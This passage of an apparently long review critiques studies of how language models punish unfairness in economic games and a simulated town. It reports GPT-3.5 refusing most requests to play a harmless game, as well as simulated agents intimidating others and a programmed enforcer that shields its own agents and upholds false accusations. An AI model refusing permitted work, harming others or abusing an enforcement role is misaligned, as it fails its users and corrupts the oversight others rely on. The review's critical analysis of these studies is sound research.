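Blocking worked by design, since the software refused every attempt. In the third study, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witness evidence, and crime was lower in four of the five pairs of runs. But after 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour.

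This is weak evidence that models ignore penalties. The researchers estimated that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence and that a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. Victims and witnesses would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make intimidation a net loss.

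One agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes in the second study and 86% in the third. It was instructed in its profile to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The studies therefore mostly tested whether sanctions could override one agent's instructions. They used a single model and covered a few simulated days.

The researchers also describe crimes as retribution when the victim had reported someone. In the third study, 32 of the 272 crimes, or about one in eight, were of this kind. An offender choosing at random among nine other agents would target any particular one about one time in nine, so these figures alone don't establish that the motive was revenge.

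In the fourth study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, which had its own interests, run the town's enforcement. When that organisation was honest, no crimes occurred. When it was dishonest, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against agents from the other organisations. When every organisation checked the records for itself, the same dishonest tactics led to no crimes or false convictions.

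The researchers had programmed the cheating, so the experiment shows what a self-interested enforcer could do but not whether a model would choose to do it. Two of the three researchers had designed the record system that performed best. They did not program how the two honest organisations' agents responded. The researchers expected these agents to stop complaining once complaints had no effect, but the agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. None of the agents proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation.

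## What explains why some models punish more than others?

No single explanation fits every model. The rule "punish any unequal split, whatever the cost" describes Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 almost perfectly, but not o3-mini, which punished slight unfairness far less when punishing was expensive. The strongest models' low punishment rates could come from leniency or from unwillingness to pay, and the published results don't separate the two. Researchers have also proposed that simulated emotion drives punishment and that stronger models revise their beliefs as they play, but the data support both ideas less well than the researchers suggest.

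Most of the evidence comes from two papers that are not independent, one by Lei and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues. They share three authors and apparently the same 1,017 human participants, since the average age and questionnaire scores match exactly across the papers.

### A rule against every unequal split

If a model follows a fixed rule, such as punishing every unequal split and no even one, its punishment should not depend on how unfair a split is or on what punishing costs. In Liu and colleagues' game, 50 of the 60 rounds had an unequal split, so a player following that rule would punish in 83% of rounds. DeepSeek-V3 punished in 82%, and Qwen3 Instruct punished in 83% in FairMindSim.

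Different choices can produce the same average, so an average near 83% does not prove that a model follows the rule. The table shows the rates by split and cost, using the coefficients of Liu and colleagues' regression.

| Player | Even split (average over all costs) | 16–14, free | 16–14, costing 9 points | 20–10, free | 20–10, costing 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
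| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| People | 10% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |

DeepSeek-V3 followed the rule almost exactly, and DeepSeek-R1 came close, but o3-mini did not follow it. When punishing meant giving up 9 of its 10 points, o3-mini punished about a third of 16–14 splits but most 20–10 splits, so it took into account both the unfairness of the split and the points it would lose. This is hard to see in its average rates because it punished nearly everything when it had to give up few points. GPT-3.5 broke the rule differently, by punishing about half of the even splits.

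The instructions may have suggested the rule, because they described a 15–15 split as possibly fair and all other splits as not absolutely fair. People read equivalent instructions, so the wording alone can't explain why models punished more than people did. But a model that follows instructions literally might treat that description as a rule about when to punish. Liu and colleagues suggest that models default to a learned "correct answer" of punishing unfairness. Running the game without the sentence about fairness would show how much of the effect comes from the prompt.

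### Excuses that the game never offered

Lei and colleagues also suggest that mid-level models follow such a rule because they can't process mitigating factors. Their game can't test this because it varies only the split and the cost of punishing. A high cost gives the observer a reason not to punish, but it doesn't make the divider's conduct more excusable.

The explanation also doesn't explain why some models rarely punish. Gemini 3 Pro punished in only 13% of rounds, although none of the dividers had an excuse, so a better grasp of excuses cannot account for its low rate.

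A small change to the game would test Lei and colleagues' explanation. In Liu and colleagues' version, the divider and the recipient earn the 30 points together, for example by solving arithmetic problems. In half of the rounds, the experimenter could tell the observer that the divider had solved most of the problems, which would give the divider a reason to keep more. If Lei and colleagues are right, this should lower punishment by frontier models and make little difference to mid-level ones. The test would need splits that frontier models usually punish, because a model that punishes in 13% of rounds can't punish much less. Experiments that do include excuses have mostly found no clear trend with capability.

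### Leniency or self-interest?

A low punishment rate can come from mercy or from selfishness, since a purely selfish observer never pays to punish. Lei and colleagues call low punishment "restraint", while Li and Shirado describe the lower cooperation and punishment of reasoning models as "calculated greed". These terms imply opposite moral judgements of what may be the same behaviour.

Lei and colleagues tested how well a purely selfish model of behaviour predicts each player's choices. It correctly predicted about 88% of Gemini 3 Pro's choices and 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Because the selfish model always predicts that the player will not punish, these figures are just the share of rounds without punishment. They are not strong evidence of selfishness, since a player who held back equally often out of mercy would get the same score.

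It is more informative to ask which splits a model punished. Lei and colleagues also fitted a static fairness model, which assumes that a player has a fixed dislike of unequal splits. They compared the two using the Akaike information criterion (AIC),

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters the researchers fitted and $L$ is the likelihood of the observed choices under the fitted model. A lower score is better, and each extra parameter adds 2 points, so a more complicated model must fit noticeably better to win.

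For Gemini 3 Pro, the selfish model scores 28.6 and the fairness model 20.4, where lower is better. This 8.2-point gap favours the fairness model by about 60 to 1, since $e^{8.2/2} \approx 60$. The fairness model also predicts more of the choices correctly (92%). Gemini 3 Pro's few punishments were therefore probably not random slips by a selfish player. The scores don't explain why it left most unfair splits unpunished. It may have considered them tolerable, or disliked them but not enough to pay to punish them.

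Rounds in which punishing is free can separate these possibilities, because selfish players then have no reason to hold back. People punished 84% of 20–10 splits when punishing was free and 32% when it cost 9 points. Much of people's apparent leniency towards more unfair splits is therefore reluctance to give up points. They were more tolerant of 16–14 splits, punishing only 39% of them even when it was free.

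We can't make the same comparison for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Lei and colleagues describe costs that start at 1 point and publish only each model's average over all rounds. Adding rounds where punishing is free, or reporting punishment rates separately for each cost, would show whether these models are lenient or just unwilling to give up points.

### Did reasoning methods bring in a competitive mindset?

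Li and Shirado do not think reasoning models are purely selfish. OpenAI's o1 contributed more when it started with more points, and it became more cooperative over repeated rounds with GPT-4o. It also punished in 59% of third-party trials, whereas a purely selfish player would never punish in them.

They conjecture that reasoning makes models less cooperative because reasoning models may have inherited a tendency to treat other players as opponents. Some reasoning techniques, they argue, go back to programs that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built to beat professional poker players. Poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the others lose, whereas in most problems of cooperation everyone can gain.

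Li and Shirado did not test this idea, and it fits their cooperation results better than their punishment results. In their second-party game, spending 6 points to remove 30 from the partner narrows the partner's lead from 150 points to 126, so a competitive mindset should increase punishment. But the reasoning model punished less in every pair.

The historical argument is also weak. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps. Researchers developed the method largely on arithmetic and common-sense questions, which involve no opponent. A proper test would be to train separate copies of one model to reason on competitive games, cooperative games or mathematics, and then compare how they punish.

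### Does emotion drive punishment?

People often punish because unfairness makes them angry. Liu and colleagues argue that something similar happens in language models. In each round, players rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after choosing. All four models reported more unpleasant feelings about unfair splits than people did.

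To test whether emotion affects punishment, Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking for these ratings. Asking for them made people and all four models punish more. The table compares this effect with two measures of how closely punishment followed the ratings. The first three columns of figures use SHAP, the method described earlier that divides credit for predicting a player's choices among the inputs.

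| Player | Credit to unfairness | Credit to cost | Credit to reported emotion | Correlation between unpleasant feelings and punishment | Odds of punishing multiplied by asking about emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 31% | 35% | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 9% | 27% | 65% | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 21% | 63% | 0.62 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37% | 11% | 52% | 0.44 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 28% | 18% | 0.10 | 170 |

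Asking about emotion had a larger effect on three of the four models than on people. The weaker the link between a model's reported emotions and its punishment choices, the more the question affected it, from GPT-3.5 (weakest link, largest effect) to o3-mini (strongest link, smallest effect). We would expect the opposite if the question raised punishment by making emotion more influential. With only four models, this pattern could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the question works through emotion.

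### The control that only people received

The human part of this experiment was better controlled. Liu and colleagues had 76 people play 5 rounds without rating their emotions, 10 rounds with ratings and 5 more without. Punishment rose when the ratings began and stayed higher after they stopped. Another 66 people solved simple sums instead, clicking their answers on the same kind of grid. The sums did not change how often they punished, so neither practice nor the extra task explains the rise.

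Liu and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found more punishment in the emotion group. That comparison overstates the certainty of the result, because it seems to count 1,420 decisions as if each came from a different person. The comparisons within each group don't have this problem.

The models did no sums, so the effect on them could come from any difference between the two prompts. Models asked for emotion ratings wrote two numbers before their choice and two after it, while the others wrote only their choice. The prompt that asked for ratings also included a sample answer to show the format, in which the player feels bad about the split, punishes and then feels better. A model could copy this pattern without any emotion affecting its decision.

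People and models also judged different splits in this experiment, which weakens the comparison between them. The splits shown to people gave the recipient between 10% and 23% of the money, while the unfair splits shown to models gave the recipient between 33% and 47%. People may have reacted less to the emotion question because their splits were much more unfair, so the finding that three models reacted more strongly than people is uncertain.

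### How much of the effect passes through emotion?

Liu and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of unfairness's effect on punishment passes through emotion. Unfairness might increase unpleasant feelings, which might then increase punishment. For unfair splits only, the table shows how many percentage points punishment rose when the recipient got about 1.4 points less, and how much of that rise passed through reported emotion.

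| Player | Total rise | Through emotion, average cost | Through emotion, low cost | Through emotion, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 8.1 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, nearly all of the effect of unfairness on punishment passed through reported emotion, compared with about a fifth in people. But the effect through emotion was larger than in people only for o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 punished slight and larger unfairness at nearly the same rate, so unfairness had little total effect on its punishment.

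As punishing became more expensive, the effect of emotion weakened in people and strengthened in the reasoning models. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion pushes these models towards punishment when cost should restrain them. A simpler explanation is that o3-mini's choices varied more when punishing was expensive. It punished almost every unfair split when punishing was cheap, which left little variation for the emotion ratings to predict, but only some splits when punishing was expensive.

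The models' ratings may also have followed from their choices instead of causing them. People rated their feelings about the split before they saw the cost of punishing. The models' prompt gave the split and the cost together, then asked for the ratings and the choice in a single answer. A reasoning model could make its choice before writing the answer and then report feelings to match.

Some evidence suggests that the cost of punishing affected the models' ratings. DeepSeek-V3 reported more unpleasant feelings about the split when punishing cost more, although the cost had nothing to do with how fair the split was. People's ratings hardly changed with cost. The models' ratings therefore don't measure only their reaction to unfairness.

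### Reported emotion need not be felt emotion

Each model was playing a particular human participant, so its emotion ratings may be predictions of what that person would feel. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about emotion in its reasoning than people did when explaining their choices, but it had to consider emotions because the prompt asked it to rate them.

Contrary to what Liu and colleagues argue, their experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that models merely reproduce a link between emotion and punishment in their training text. A model trained on many stories in which angry people punish could become more likely to write "punish" after writing that it feels bad. Asking about emotion would then increase punishment even if the model had nothing like a feeling.

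*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added emotional content to moral situations, instead of asking models to report emotions, and then asked them how acceptable the conduct was. Positive emotions made models judge it more acceptable and negative emotions less so, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. This is better evidence than self-reports that emotional content can change a moral judgement, but it doesn't show that the models felt anything. The result also may not carry over to costly punishment, because the models didn't have to give anything up to reach a verdict.

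Liu and colleagues suggest looking inside the models for activity related to emotion. If increasing or reducing that activity, with the prompt unchanged, changed how much the models punished, the emotional explanation would be much stronger. That result would show that the activity affects choices, but not that the model experiences it as emotion.

### Do models change their beliefs as they play?

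The explanation that Lei and colleagues favour is that models adjust their commitment to fairness from round to round. They express it in a mathematical model called BREM, short for Belief-Reward Alignment Behavior Evolution Model. For player $i$ in round $j$, it first calculates the player's inclination to punish:

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \beta_1 \, b_{i,j-1} \, E_j + \beta_2 \, R_{i,j-1} - C$$

$b_{i,j-1}$ is how strongly the player believed in fairness after the previous round, and $E_j$ is how unfair the current split is. Because they are multiplied, a strong belief matters more when the split is very unfair. $R_{i,j-1}$ is what the player has earned so far, rescaled to stay comparable with the other terms. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how much belief and earnings matter, and $C$ is a fixed threshold the player must overcome to punish.

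BREM then turns the inclination into a probability of punishing:

$$P_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Phi_{i,j}}}$$

An inclination of zero gives a 50% chance of punishing, and a higher inclination gives a higher chance. After the player chooses, the belief changes:

$$b_{i,j} = b_{i,j-1} + \eta\,(y_{i,j} - P_{i,j})$$

The choice $y_{i,j}$ is 1 if the player punished and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Punishing strengthens the belief and accepting the split weakens it, and the change is larger when the choice was more surprising. Lei and colleagues relate this updating to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs.

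Suppose the belief strength, the unfairness and $\beta_1$ are all 1, the threshold is 0.5, earnings have no effect and the learning rate is 0.5. The inclination is then 0.5, so the player has a 62% chance of punishing. If the player punishes, the belief rises to 1.19 and the chance of punishing the same split next time is 67%. If the player accepts, the belief falls to 0.69 and the chance falls to 55%.

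As published, the formula has no term for the cost of punishing in the current round, although that cost is one of the two things the game varies. The constant $C$ can't represent this cost because $C$ is the same in every round. Past costs affect accumulated earnings, but players get 10 points a round and can never lose more than they receive, so earnings mostly track how long the game has lasted.

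### Do more advanced models adapt more?

The fit scores that Lei and colleagues report seem to contradict their conclusions that BREM captures how most models behave and that more advanced models adapt better. The table lists the AIC for four accounts of behaviour, with models ordered from highest to lowest published exam score. A lower AIC means a better fit.

| Player | Purely selfish | Static fairness | BREM | BREM without updating |
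|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.0 | 41.9 | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.6 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.4 | 27.6 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 32.5 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.5 | 40.4 | 38.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 75.6 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.5 | 32.7 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 85.2 | 27.3 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
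| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.6 | 38.6 | 29.7 | 42.8 |

Static fairness, which involves no learning, best fits both people and the four models with the highest exam scores. The full version of BREM fits best only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which have the two lowest exam scores. Its lead for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about half a point, which is too small to matter.

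The last column shows the fit with the learning rate set to zero, which is a direct test of belief updating. This improves the AIC for seven of the ten models, but by at most about 2 points, which is the improvement from removing one parameter that does nothing. There is therefore little sign that these seven models changed their beliefs.

On average, the full version of BREM still scores slightly better than the version without updating (31.1 to 32.0), but the order reverses if GPT-4.1 is excluded. Lei and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as one of "the most advanced models", but it has the lowest exam score of the ten.

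BREM predicts a slightly larger share of choices correctly than static fairness for most models, and Lei and colleagues rely heavily on this. But accuracy does not penalise extra parameters, which is why AIC is used. They also checked that BREM could predict rounds it had not been fitted to. The detailed results cover only Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-R1, and both fit better without updating.

BREM's success with those two models supports the fixed-rule explanation instead. Without updating, BREM reduces to a stable tendency to punish sufficiently unfair splits, apart from the effect of accumulated earnings. This version predicts 99% of Qwen3 Instruct's choices, although it omits the cost of punishing in that round.

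GPT-4.1's choices seem to depend on what happened earlier in the game, but this may not mean that it revised a belief. If it could see its earlier answers, a habit of repeating them would produce the same pattern. BREM infers the belief only from the choices, so its results cannot separate the two explanations. Shuffling or hiding the earlier answers shown to the model would help to distinguish them.

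### What personas contribute

Models punish at different rates partly because they play their assigned personas differently. Liu and colleagues ran all four models again without personas. The punishment rates below are averages over all 60 rounds, and the emotion columns show the share of SHAP credit that went to reported emotion.

| Model | Punishment rate with persona | Without persona | Credit to emotion with persona | Without persona |
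|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 85% | 18% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 75% | 65% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 83% | 52% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 83% | 63% | 51% |

Without personas, both DeepSeek models punished in 83% of rounds, exactly the rate the fixed rule predicts. Personas made DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini somewhat more lenient and made agents built from the same model vary more, which brought the models closer to people, who also vary a good deal. But traits such as depression or sensitivity to injustice were more strongly related to punishment in the models than in people.

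Personas also account for part of the apparent importance of emotion. Each persona listed scores for emotional reactivity and depression, which may have encouraged the model to act emotionally. When o3-mini played without a persona, the credit for emotion fell from 65% to 41% and the credit for cost rose from 27% to 44%. The claim that models put emotion before cost therefore doesn't hold for o3-mini without a persona.

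The persona changed the punishment rate by at most 7 percentage points, much less than the gap between models and people, so it can't be the main reason these four models punished so often. Lei and colleagues did not publish a similar test for their ten models, so personas might matter more for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which punished much less.

### What the rest of the prompt contributes

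GPT-3.5 refused more than 90% of requests to play until Liu and colleagues added a message saying that it was a fictional participant in a hypothetical task with no real consequences. The other models did not get this message, so GPT-3.5's unusual results, including its punishment of even splits, may come partly from its instructions. This is another reason not to treat GPT-3.5 as the start of a trend that later models continued.

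In Liu and colleagues' game, as in FairMindSim, turning off the randomness in the models' answers made little difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate stayed at 79% and DeepSeek-V3's moved from 82% to 81%.

The overlap between the papers also helps identify the DeepSeek model that Lei and colleagues labelled inconsistently. DeepSeek-R1 punished in 79% of rounds in both papers. If Lei and colleagues had used the March 2025 version of V3, as they state in their list of versions, its rate should have been close to the 82% that Liu and colleagues found for that version. Lei and colleagues reported 71%, which suggests that they tested the newer V3.2, unless their prompt affected V3 but not R1.

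Neither paper varied the description of the game. In Teo's public goods game, renaming the penalty changed contributions considerably, though the payoffs stayed the same. A similar test of FairMindSim would remove the instruction to act on prosocial values and the word "unfair" from the description of each split. If Qwen3 Instruct still punished every unequal split, this behavior would more likely come from its training than from the prompt.
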